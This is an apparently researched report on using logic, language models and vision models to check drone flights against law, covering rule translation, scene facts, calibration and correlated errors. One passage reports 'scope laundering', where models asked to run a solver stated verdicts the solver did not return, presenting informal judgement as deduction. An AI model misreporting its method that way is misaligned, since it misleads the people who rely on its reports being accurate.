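Allowing several readings matters because many sentences are ambiguous. "An observer must watch every drone" could require a single observer for all the drones or allow a different one for each, and FOL-Proof is designed to accept either translation.

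In the tests with deliberate changes, FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every altered one, more than 64,000 in total. The best language model judge was correct on 74.4% of the formulas for the longer sentences. On translations that three small models produced, FOL-Proof agreed with the reference answers at least 99.7% of the time.

Some of the remaining disagreements arose because the grammar allows readings that people rarely intend. FOL-Proof accepted 52 translations that didn't match the reference answers, all with readings that the grammar allows. Five were legitimate alternatives that the reference answers had left out, but others were unlikely readings, such as "no A is P" for sentences of the form "some A is not P". A sign that reads "All drones may not enter the park" has a similar ambiguity. Most people would take it as a ban on all drones, but it can also mean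 that not every drone may enter. A grammar would probably allow both, so this kind of check could certify a rule based on the lenient reading. Lawyers can exclude that reading by using information that a grammar doesn't contain, such as the purpose of the rule.

FOL-Proof is also far from ready for drone law. It handles only a controlled subset of English, and long sentences can have thousands of possible analyses. Its logic has no functions or equality, so it can't directly express a distance greater than 50 metres or check the reversed inequality as written.

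Clark and Katz also tested FOL-Proof on reasoning problems, letting a program answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence involved. All the answers were correct, but the program answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions in the three collections.

### What a contract leaves unsaid

Even a faithful translation can fail to support a conclusion that any lawyer would draw, because legal texts rely on unstated assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, June 2026) studied this using confidentiality agreements from an existing dataset, ContractNLI. Each example pairs a contract passage with a statement, and the label records whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

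The original labels reflected ordinary legal interpretation. Wang and colleagues relabelled the examples by strict logic, so that a passage entails a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the passage is. One passage lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This doesn't strictly entail that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

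Under the strict definition, 71 entailments and 18 contradictions became neutral. It isn't entirely clear how many examples people relabelled, because the paper's text gives 400 but the totals in its table add up to 500. The figure of 500 fits better with the final dataset. The researchers later added only entailed or contradicted examples, bringing the total to 610, and the table's 295 neutral examples make up 48% of that, which matches the share the paper reports. If 500 is correct, about a third of the original 210 entailments depended on something not stated in the contract.

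Wang and colleagues then compared four methods. In the first, a model simply answered, and in the second it answered after a more structured prompt. In the other two, it translated the passage and the statement into logic. Either the model itself then gave the verdict, or the researchers ran the solver Z3 on the formulas. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Logic, model's verdict | Logic, solver's verdict |
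|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

The paper concludes that formal structure improves accuracy, but this holds for only three of the five models, and the structured prompt alone made all of them less accurate. The solver was less accurate than the model's own verdict in every row, partly because some code didn't run, which affected 28.7% of Llama's answers but none of Claude's. The paper's error breakdown doesn't explain much more, since Claude's solver errors total 12% in the breakdown but 25.5% elsewhere in the paper.

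The model's higher score needs a caveat, because the verdicts did not always come from the solver. The prompt required the models to run the solver to reach a verdict, but they often gave "entailed" or "contradicted" when the solver, given the same formulas, returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% excluding invalid code). In these cases, an informal judgement of the text was presented as a logical deduction. Such a verdict may well be right, but it lacks the guarantee that makes logic useful. Software can prevent this by reading the verdict from the solver's output rather than relying on the model's account of what it did.

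Unstated assumptions are a problem for drones too, because a missing assumption, like a missing fact, can make a ban more lenient. A translated rule might ban flights over a `gathering` while the facts mention only a `concert_audience`. Unless someone has written down that a concert audience is a gathering, the program will treat a flight over the concert as lawful.

### Ten wrong approvals out of 179

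Amazon's service shows what it can cost to reject doubtful translations. Three language models translate a chatbot's answer into logic, and by default the service approves the answer only if all three translations agree and the solver can derive its conclusion from the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The research paper, which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first posted in November 2025 under the same title, reports soundness above 99%, and defines soundness as

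soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

In the published version, An and colleagues report 1,689 decisions about answers to questions on written policies. The service approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1689, or 99.4%. But it approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, a recall of 14.9%. A service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they report the low recall alongside it.

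Of the 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18, which is the more useful figure for someone who relies on an approval. With a single translation instead of three, the service made 344 approvals, of which 27 were wrong, or about one in 13. Requiring agreement therefore removed almost half of the correct approvals and made approvals only slightly more reliable, so most of the gain in soundness came from approving less often.

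Improving the rules worked better. The figures above are for policies that nobody had checked after translation. In a separate test on an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules using the service's feedback. One translated rule denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another granted them to passengers who had been denied boarding. The model had missed that the second was an exception to the first. After the corrections, correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, while wrong ones fell from two to none. The test was small, however, and about two-thirds of its cases had been used in making the corrections.

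### What happens to a rejected rule?

When the translation of a ban is rejected, the affected flights have to stop until somebody supplies a correct rule. If an engineer just leaves the ban out, the program finds no violation and the drone may fly where the law forbids it.

Relying on automatic certification alone is impractical. If a check certifies each correct rule with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it certifies all 20 rules of a correct program with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

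Rejected rules are much less of a problem when people can review them, because there is usually plenty of time to check a law's translation before any flight. After Claude's repairs, 22 of the 150 Texas traffic rules still failed the round trip, few enough for a lawyer to read. Checking an operator's request just before take-off is harder, since each false alarm delays the mission.

A person also needs to check the translations that pass. In the human check of the Texas rules, one of the 14 passing translations had a detail wrong. At that rate, about nine of the 128 traffic rules that passed would contain a mistake. Amrollahi and colleagues consider it impractical to check large bodies of law by hand, but one country's rules for small drones are probably short enough for a lawyer to read every translation.

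## Vision models that supply the facts

A lawyer can confirm that the park rule bans flight over people, but the drone still has to locate them. Maps don't show people, so their positions have to come from a camera. NeuroSymLand, the landing system whose rules a language model drafted, is a useful example of turning a picture into a set of facts because its designers describe each step.

### From pixels to facts

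NeuroSymLand begins with segmentation, which gives every pixel a label. (The main alternative, detection, draws a box around each object.) Qian and colleagues used SegFormer-B0, a small transformer, and trained it further on drone photographs. For each pixel it returns a probability for each label in the vocabulary, such as `grass`, `water` or `person`. Ordinary software does the rest:

1. For each label, it keeps the pixels whose probability is above a threshold.
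2. It joins neighbouring pixels into regions and discards very small ones.
3. It measures each region's area, centre and shape, and estimates how flat it is.
4. It computes relations between regions, such as `near_to`.
5. It writes everything down as probabilistic facts.

The result is a scene graph, a network in which the regions are the points and the relations are the lines between them. For a lawn beside a pond, part of it might look like this in ProbLog notation (the numbers are invented):

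```
0.92::grass(r1).
0.85::water(r2).
0.70::near_to(r1, r2).
```

The third number differs in kind from the other two. In the earlier paper by Qian and colleagues, the software can calculate `near_to` from the distance between two regions, with a curve that falls as the distance grows. `adjacent_to` depends on the gap between their edges, and `contain` on how much they overlap. So even when the distance is known exactly, the software may still write 0.70 because an engineer decided that this distance counts as 70% near. The reasoner then multiplies this number with the others as if it were a probability.

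A landing site may also have several obstacles around it. To find how strongly it is near *any* of them, the software combines the values two at a time:

x ⊕ y = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

Three obstacles with a value of 0.3 each give 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The result rises with every neighbour added, although the paper describes it as insensitive to their exact number. If the segmentation breaks one hedge into three pieces, the value more than doubles, though this mistake at least makes the program stricter.

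### Where on the ground is a pixel?

NeuroSymLand's published safety margins are in pixels. Pixels are enough to choose the best spot in an image, but a program can't check a legal limit of 50 metres without the objects' positions on the ground.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSLiveBench-UAV*, a test of vision models on drone photographs, give a standard way to calculate this. Each pixel corresponds to a ray that leaves the camera in a certain direction, and the software follows the ray until it meets the ground:

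q = C + λ Rᵀ K⁻¹ u

Here u contains the pixel's coordinates, K describes the lens, R is the direction the camera points, and C is the camera's position. The software sets λ, the depth along the ray, so that the point q lies on the ground.

Small errors in R can shift a person's estimated position by several metres. Suppose a drone 60 metres up sees a person 30 degrees below the horizon. The calculation places the person 104 metres away. If the true angle is 28 degrees, the person is 113 metres away, so a two-degree error shifts the estimate by 9 metres. When the camera points straight down, the same error shifts it by only 2 metres. The calculation also assumes that people stand on the ground. If the drone saw someone at 30 degrees on a roof 10 metres high, the calculation would place them about 17 metres too far away.

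The label's score doesn't reflect any of this. An engineer could treat the camera as ProMis treats its maps, by varying the angle at random many times and counting how often the person ends up under c2.

### Things without a label

NeuroSymLand has no label for a tent, a horse or a power line, so the segmentation model has to label their pixels as something else, which could be `obstacle`, `unlabeled` or the name of something that looks similar. A wrong label can be harmless. For example, if the model labels a horse as `dog`, the published rules still treat it as a hazard inside a paved landing area because they group dogs with people.

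Labelling a region `unlabeled` is only partly safe. The drone can't land on the region, since the rules accept only paved areas, dirt and grass, but none of the published rules makes it dangerous to land *beside* it. The object there is missing from the facts, so the program treats its surroundings as clear.

The program also has to infer legal terms such as "assembly of people" from the people detected in the image, because no pixel carries that label. Joining neighbouring pixels into regions makes this harder, since twenty people packed tightly together may become a single `person` region, while twenty spread across a lawn become twenty. The count is therefore least reliable for dense crowds, which matter most under EU law. A detector that draws a separate box around each person would suit this rule better, although it can also miss people hidden behind others.

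### Two satellite pictures and one fact per position

ProMis uses a vision model more narrowly, to find places that changed between two satellite pictures. Kohaut and colleagues trained this model, ChangeFormer, on LEVIR-CD, a collection of such pairs from growing suburbs. The network extracts features from both pictures at four scales, uses a learned module to compare them, and enlarges the result into a map of each pixel's probability of change. Software then matches the pixels to positions and writes one fact for each, such as `0.15::change(x0)`.

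The fact doesn't include what changed, and it covers only the period between the two pictures. If a building went up after volunteers last edited the map but before the first picture, it appears in both pictures, so the probability of change stays low.

Kohaut and colleagues show examples of ChangeFormer's output but give no accuracy figure for the combined system. In their main example, the model found the unmapped building, which suggests that disagreements between the model and the map could help find outdated maps. But it also missed some construction sites. This is the more serious problem, because the example rule contains `\+ change(X)` and so becomes more lenient at a missed site. Without a measured miss rate, an operator can't tell how often this would happen.

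### Choosing among 72 landing sites

NeuroSymLand's rules turn the facts about each region into a hazard score and a safety score. A region with a high enough safety score must then pass the multi-frame gate. It passes only if the rules have not classified it as hazardous in any of the last few pictures and its position and size have stayed stable.

The gate removes errors that appear in only some pictures. Suppose the segmentation misses a person in one picture out of five, and the gate covers five pictures. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person every time is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. But if the person is sitting under a tree, the segmentation may miss them in all five pictures for the same reason, and the gate doesn't help. The gate also rejects some good sites. A clear lawn with a false alarm in 5% of pictures would fail 23% of the time.

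Qian and colleagues tested the system in AirSim, a flight simulator, on 72 scenes that included streets, car parks and construction sites. A result counted as correct if the chosen point lay inside an area that people had marked as safe. They compared it with four other methods:

- PEACE, which finds safe areas with a segmentation model that takes text prompts.
- SegOpticalFlow, which uses the same segmentation as NeuroSymLand but scores sites by how the picture moves.
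- SafeUAV, a small network trained to mark safe areas.
- LLMExplain, in which the small model Phi-3.5-Vision receives the picture and the safety rules and picks a site.

The table separates wrong choices from scenes where a method found no site. For successful cases, the last two columns give the distance from the chosen point to the nearest obstacle. In a fifth of these cases, the distance was shorter than the figure in the last column.

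| Method | Safe site | Wrong site | No site | Median distance (pixels) | Closest fifth (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSymLand | 61 | 11 | 0 | 120 | 28 |
| NeuroSymLand, hand-written rules | 58 | 13 | 1 | 105 | 41 |
| PEACE | 57 | 15 | 0 | 84 | 42 |
| SegOpticalFlow | 53 | 10 | 9 | 159 | 51 |
| SafeUAV | 47 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 18 |
| LLMExplain | 37 | 35 | 0 | 52 | 13 |

NeuroSymLand found more safe sites than any other system, but its lead over PEACE is small. Even if it succeeded in every scene where PEACE did, plus four more, equally good systems would produce a result this uneven by luck one time in eight. The scoring may also have hurt PEACE and SafeUAV, which mark areas instead of points. The researchers used the centre of the largest area, and if that area is a car park that wraps around a building, its centre can be on the building's roof.

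Wrong choices matter more for safety than failures to find a site, because a drone that finds no site can fly on and look elsewhere unless its battery is nearly empty. NeuroSymLand chose a site in every scene and was wrong in 11, while SegOpticalFlow was wrong in 10 and found no site in nine. The closest fifth of NeuroSymLand's sites are also nearer to obstacles than the closest fifth of PEACE's, perhaps because NeuroSymLand's successes include harder scenes.

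On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer that a drone can carry, the system needed about one second per picture. Segmentation and tidying up took 41% of that time, and building the scene graph took 53%. Once the facts were available, the logical reasoning took 20 milliseconds, or 1.9%. One second is long if something is moving, since a cyclist at 5 metres per second covers 5 metres between two pictures. The test scenes contained few moving objects.

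### False water and misnamed pipes

Qian and colleagues describe two difficult scenes. In one, the segmentation wrongly labelled several small patches near the edge of a good landing area as water. NeuroSymLand still chose a safe point, as did some of the other methods. Qian and colleagues credit the rules, which weigh the distance to each patch and its probability instead of simply excluding pixels.

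A simpler reason such errors are tolerable is that the rules treat nearby water as a hazard, so a false patch of water can only reduce the landing area. The drone can still land as long as one clean area remains. The same number of scattered errors labelling real puddles as paving would have been much more dangerous.

In the other scene, the segmentation labelled the paved landing area as gravel and a set of pipes as paving. No method found a safe site. The published rules show why NeuroSymLand had so little chance:

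```
landable_area(X) :- paved_area(X).
landable_area(X) :- dirt(X).
landable_area(X) :- grass(X).
```

Gravel is not on this list, so the real landing area was never a candidate, but the pipes were. The hazard rules could have rejected the pipes if something had labelled them `obstacle`, but their only label was `paved_area`. Another rule excludes rough surfaces, but the roughness estimate comes from the same picture. The multi-frame gate doesn't help either if the model makes the same mistake in every picture.

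The rules can't detect the errors in this case because the false facts are consistent with one another. Each fact is plausible, and together they describe an ordinary scene with a paved area surrounded by gravel. Better rules wouldn't help without a second source of information, such as a depth sensor that measures the shape of the pipes. Qian and colleagues attribute most of the 11 wrong choices to false facts from the segmentation, so improving the rules would probably have helped little.

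### Asking whether a predicate is true

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. An engineer can turn almost any predicate into a question, such as "Is anyone under the trees?", instead of choosing a label from a fixed list.

Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, use the model's probabilities as well as its answer. They let it reply "true", "false" or "null", where "null" means that the picture doesn't show enough to tell. If "null" is the most likely reply, the fact gets a probability of 0.5. Otherwise, the probability is

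p = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

This handles missing facts well. When the camera can't see what is under c2, the program receives `0.5::person_below(c2)` instead of no fact, so a drone set to be cautious stays away.

But the formula ignores "null" whenever it is the second most likely reply. Suppose the model assigns 0.01 to "true", 0.50 to "false" and 0.49 to "null". Then p is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, and the probability that the drone may enter is 0.98, even though almost half the weight was on "null", the reply for "can't tell". A safer version for drones would weight "null" by its probability.

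Azran and colleagues tested the method on a simulated household robot, with GPT-4.1 judging the predicates. The robot completed 86.7% of simple tasks, 57.1% of medium ones and 66.7% of hard ones. When it treated GPT-4.1's answers as either true or false, it completed 40.0%, 21.4% and 0%. The samples appear small (the percentages match 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard tasks), but the differences are large. Part of the gain comes from the planner, which looks for a plan that works in all the likely situations. For example, when a bowl might be in a closed cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first.

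The update also treats each new picture as independent evidence. Starting from even odds, five pictures that each give a probability of 0.8 raise the total to 0.999. This is reasonable if the robot walks around the object, but not if a hovering drone photographs the same bush five times.

Open questions again risk mismatched names, such as `pedestrian` and `person_below`. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) prevents this by restricting what the model can write. The model first lists the objects in the picture, then fills in predicates from a declared vocabulary, using only the listed objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed objects almost perfectly, but its predicates were less reliable, with F1 scores from 0.85 in kitchen scenes to 1.00 in some scenes with toy blocks. The restriction guarantees that the facts are well formed but not that they are true, and if the model misses a person in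 the first step, the predicates cannot include that person.

Good accuracy on single predicates can also be misleading. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), accuracy on two real robots ranged from 60% to 100% depending on the predicate, and one wrong value could make planning fail. A model that is right about each of 30 predicates 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 30 right only 40% of the time.

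A model could also report people in a park because parks usually have people in them, without relying on the picture. Tests without pictures suggest that such assumptions aren't the main source of the answers. On 5,000 questions about aerial views in *Embodied-BenchClaw* (2026), models averaged 65.39% with the picture and 29.82% without it, which was close to guessing. In *ViPlan* (2025), a system that relied on a model to judge predicates completed no tasks when the pictures were blank. Models may still answer from what is usually true when the picture is unclear.

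### Near and far from above

Most of these robots view tables and kitchens from close range. A drone's view is harder to interpret, and the legally relevant predicates are often spatial.

In *SpatialUAV*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) marked objects in real drone pictures and asked which was nearer, or in which clock-face direction one lay. People scored 97.6 on distance and 95.4 on direction. GPT-5.4 scored 53.6 and 50.6, while Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model with freely available weights, scored 69.7 and 60.4. Larger pictures did not help Qwen, whose direction score fell slightly to 58.9. The correct answers for distance came from another model's depth estimates, which people then checked.

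Newer models are much better at some of this. In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 77.35 on judging which way a vehicle was facing, while no model from outside OpenAI reached 15. But GPT-6 Astra scored only 46.49 when it had to find the nearest or farthest vehicle and draw a box around it. An inaccurate box around the right vehicle counts as wrong, so this score probably understates how often the model chose correctly.

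Astra scored 70.60 on estimating the distance from the camera to an object. If this task uses the benchmark's usual scale for numbers, an estimate 20% off scores 70. For an object 50 metres away, that is an error of 10 metres, which is too large for checking a 50-metre distance rule. It makes more sense to use the model to identify the object, and to calculate the object's location from the drone's position and camera angle, which are already available.

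However, the model performs worst when the camera points straight down, which is the best angle for the calculation. On a group of eight tasks, including vehicle recognition and finding the nearest vehicle, Astra scored 11.76 points lower with the camera pointing straight down than with it 30 degrees below the horizon. It also scored 15.81 points lower at heights above 80 metres than at heights below 40. These scores can probably be improved. Astra ran at its lowest reasoning effort, and more effort raised its score on one task about viewpoints from 57.22 to 77.22. Training on drone pictures also helps. In *Is your VLM Sky-Ready?* (2025), a model trained this way averaged 53.30, compared with 23.07 for GPT-5.

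### How to ask about an empty lawn

The park rule depends on nobody being below, but asking the model whether "nobody is below" is probably a bad idea. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) cites earlier research in which vision-language models did little better than chance on descriptions containing a negation and tended to treat "no people" like "people". One likely cause, according to *Negation-Aware Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2025), is that captions on the web rarely describe what is absent from a picture.

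Extra training reduces the problem but does not remove it. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) trained detectors on captions with negations, but the detectors still failed on phrases such as "not beside any men in suits". Much of this research concerns older kinds of model, and the newest ones may do better.

An engineer can avoid the problem by asking the vision model "Is anyone below?" and leaving the negation to the logic, which handles `\+` without error. The model must still be able to answer "null", or a person it can't see will count as absent.

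### Fixed labels or open questions?

In NeuroSymLand's test, fixed labels with rules found 61 safe sites and Phi-3.5-Vision found 37. The comparison isn't a fair test of vision-language models in general, because Phi-3.5-Vision is small and old, and it had to choose the site itself instead of judging predicates for a reasoner. PEACE is a better guide to what an open vocabulary can do, and it came within four scenes of NeuroSymLand.

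The models differ more clearly in speed and size. SegFormer labels every pixel in under half a second on a computer that fits on a drone, so every position gets a fact. PEACE and Phi-3.5-Vision ran out of memory on that computer. The most accurate model that Zhou and colleagues ran on their own hardware needed about eight seconds per question on a large data-centre chip, so 100 questions would take more than 13 minutes.

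Segmentation could supply facts for the whole picture, and the rules could select a few questions about the site for a vision-language model on the ground to answer, such as whether an area labelled as paving is really paving. A question like that might have revealed the pipes.

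## When confidence scores mislead the reasoner

The program uses a vision model's scores as probabilities, but a score of 0.15 for `change(x0)` may not mean a 15% chance that `change(x0)` is true. The program also multiplies the scores, which assumes that their errors are independent, and this may be false.

### A thousand positions

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that P(true | score = p) = p for every p. To check a person detector, an engineer could take 1,000 positions where somebody has established whether a person was there, and group them by score (the numbers are invented):

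| Score for "person" | Positions | Average score | Share with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 800 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The scores in the middle row are calibrated. In the bottom row, the detector reports too many people, which only causes detours. The error in the top row is the dangerous one, because 40 people are present where the scores imply 16.

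The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which weights the gap in each row by the row's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share_b − score_b|

Here that is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.034. A person is present at one in 20 of the positions that the park program rates as 98% likely to be clear, even though 0.034 sounds small. Published figures usually cover only the label that a model ranks first, so they combine results for people with results for everything else.

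A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful either. People were present at 175 of the 1,000 positions, so a detector that returned 0.175 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish the positions with people from those without. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) makes the same point about calibration in general.

### Doubling the raw scores

Softmax doesn't make a model's values calibrated. Doubling raw scores of 2 and 0 raises the value for "person" from 0.88 to 0.98 without changing the label. A network can therefore label every picture correctly at almost any level of confidence. Training often raises its confidence, because a network that already labels its training pictures correctly can still reduce its training loss by enlarging the raw scores.

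Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all raw scores by a constant, which an engineer fits on labelled pictures kept out of training. A constant of 2 would turn the 0.88 into 0.73.

Models can also be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and found that the three newer ones were underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of the pictures correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (ECE 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

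Calibration figures for ordinary photographs may not hold for aerial or satellite images. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 across ten datasets for a model without extra training, but 0.091 for the satellite images among them.

### Clouds over the test pictures

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, training only a small final layer for each dataset. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. These are the results for labelling whole pictures:

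| Condition | Average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.03 to 0.04 on average |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 0.66 | Below 0.2 for 13 of 16 models |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | Above 0.2 for 15 of 16 models |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 0.15 | Above 0.6 for 7 of 16 models |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.32 to 0.82 |

At level 5 the clouds cover the whole picture, so low accuracy is expected. A calibrated model would also have low confidence, but almost all of these models were overconfident.

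None of the usual remedies worked well. Neither temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures nor averaging five versions of the final layer prevented the decline. A different kind of final layer roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. Letting a model decline to answer when its confidence was low didn't help much, because it was confident about many of its wrong answers. Picking the model that was best calibrated on clean pictures wouldn't solve the problem either, because the ranking under level 3 cloud was almost unrelated to the clean ranking (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order).

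In apparent contrast, Hekler and colleagues found that the ECE of newer models fell as the pictures got worse. Worse pictures raised confidence relative to accuracy, as in the cloud tests, but these models had started out underconfident, so the two errors partly cancelled. Correcting the underconfidence first removed this effect. For one model, EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE at the harshest level by 0.034. An engineer who corrects a detector's confidence scores using pictures from sunny days could therefore make those scores less reliable in fog.

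It seems safest to measure calibration in each kind of weather and allow flights only in tested conditions. Operators will probably have to do this themselves. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on foundation models for satellite and aerial images, and none reported a calibration measure.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A vision-language model that answers in text can also state its confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this statement is also generated text, and a model may have learned how people express confidence without learning how often they are right.

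The best models are still reasonably good at stating their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

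Confidence scores from small models, the kind that might fit on a drone, are much less reliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Strong models can also be badly overconfident on harder questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that were well posed and still open, its forecasts averaged 0.617, but it solved only 9, or 0.103. The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher and 5 of the other 70. Predicting success at mathematical research is very different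 from recognising a person on a lawn, so the size of this gap is little evidence of how overconfident a drone's model would be. But scores like these could be used to choose which position to inspect first, though not to apply a rule that requires a probability of 0.95.

A model's stated confidence about a picture may also hardly depend on the picture. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes experiments that replaced the visual evidence, the reasoning or the answer with something quite different. The confidence often changed very little, and training the models to be better calibrated made this more common. A model could therefore be calibrated on average and still give no useful warning about a particular picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) also identifies wrong answers with high softmax scores, which a system that relies on those scores would accept. An engineer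 can test for this by covering c2 with a grey patch. If the model's confidence that nobody is there stays the same, it didn't come from the picture.

### A set of labels instead of one number

Conformal prediction avoids treating the score as a probability. It returns a set of labels, and the set contains the right one at a rate that the engineer chooses in advance. For a rate of 95%, it works like this:

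1. An engineer collects 99 labelled regions that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For each region, software subtracts the model's score for the *correct* label from 1.
3. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.90. (In general, for n regions and a rate of 1 − α, it takes number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. For a new region, it returns every label for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.90, meaning every label that scores at least 0.10.

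If a region scores 0.80 for grass, 0.12 for person, 0.05 for water and 0.03 for tree, the set is {grass, person}. A drone that used only the top label would land there. A more careful program can require every label in the set to be safe:

```
unsafe(X)   :- in_set(X, L), \+ safe_label(L).
may_land(X) :- in_set(X, _), \+ unsafe(X).
```

The condition `in_set(X, _)` is needed because a set can be empty. With 19 labels, a strange object might score below 0.10 for all of them. An empty set contains no unsafe label, so without that condition the drone could land on the objects that the model recognises least.

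The 95% is an average over all regions, so if 40 of 1,000 regions contain a person, the sets could omit `person` from all 40 and still be right 96% of the time. The engineer can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold for each label. With 99 labelled pictures of people, the sets would include `person` for at least 95% of the people.

That guarantee doesn't require the model's scores to be calibrated, but it does require the new regions to be exchangeable with the 99, which means that any order of the old and new regions would have been equally likely. Ninety-nine pictures from one sunny afternoon don't meet this condition for a flight in haze. If haze lowers the scores for people so that only 70% of them reach the threshold, the sets include `person` for only 70% of the people. The program receives no sign of this, and an overconfident model may even return smaller sets than before.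 The engineer would need labelled pictures taken in haze to set a new threshold.

### Two detectors and one hidden person

Even perfectly calibrated scores can give wrong results when a program combines them. Multiplying the probabilities of two statements gives the probability that both are true only if the statements are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change the probability of the other.

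Suppose a drone carries two person detectors, and each misses 10% of people. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of people. If they aren't independent, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. For example, if both detectors miss exactly the people who are under trees, the joint rate is 10%, and the second detector finds no one the first missed.

A fault that makes several inputs wrong at once is a common-cause error. Say that trees hide 5% of people from both detectors. Each detector must then also miss about 5.3% of the remaining people to reach 10% overall. If those other misses are independent, the joint rate is

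0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

which is more than five times the first estimate. A program can represent this with one shared fact, here for a person p1:

```
0.05::hidden(p1).
0.053::slip_a(p1).
0.053::slip_b(p1).
missed_a(p1) :- hidden(p1).
missed_a(p1) :- slip_a(p1).
missed_b(p1) :- hidden(p1).
missed_b(p1) :- slip_b(p1).
```

Eliminating all the other misses would only lower the joint miss rate, the share of people missed by both detectors, to 5%. Adding a sensor that fails for different reasons, or looking from another angle, would help more. To measure the joint rate, an engineer has to test both detectors on the same people and count those that both miss.

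The 0.931 that ProMis would compute for x0 also assumes that its four statements are independent. Their probabilities are 0.85, 0.841, 0.9 and 0.841, and without that assumption the answer could be anywhere from 0.741 to 1. It is lowest if the two conditions within each branch never fail together and the buildings branch fails whenever the park branch does.

### Twenty positions beside one building

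Kohaut and colleagues use an error model in which one random shift moves a whole road or building, so errors at neighbouring positions are closely related, even though they describe the positions in a landscape as independent.

Suppose a route has 20 positions beside a long, straight building. According to the map, each is 56 metres from the wall, with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the rule requires more than 50. Each position has a 0.885 probability of being lawful. Multiplying the 20 values gives 0.087, so the flight looks very likely to break the rule. But if the only error is a shift of the whole building, either all 20 positions are far enough away or none are, so the correct probability for the route is 0.885.

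Assuming independence understates the chance that the route is lawful. Every position on it must be lawful, and positions that tend to pass or fail together are more likely to all pass than independent ones. For the detectors, the same assumption overstated safety, because one working detector is enough to protect people but a shared fault disables both.

A route can also look safer than it is. Say the drone saw one person walk under the trees, who must now be below c1 or c2, with a probability of 0.5 for each. Treating these facts as independent gives a 0.25 chance that both positions are clear. The true chance is zero. ProbLog can state the connection in one line, in which the semicolon makes the two facts mutually exclusive:

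```
0.5::person_below(c1); 0.5::person_below(c2).
```

For map errors, ProMis could check the whole route in each of its 50 altered maps and count the maps in which every position is lawful. Camera errors need the same treatment, with each random tilt applied to everyone in the picture at once.

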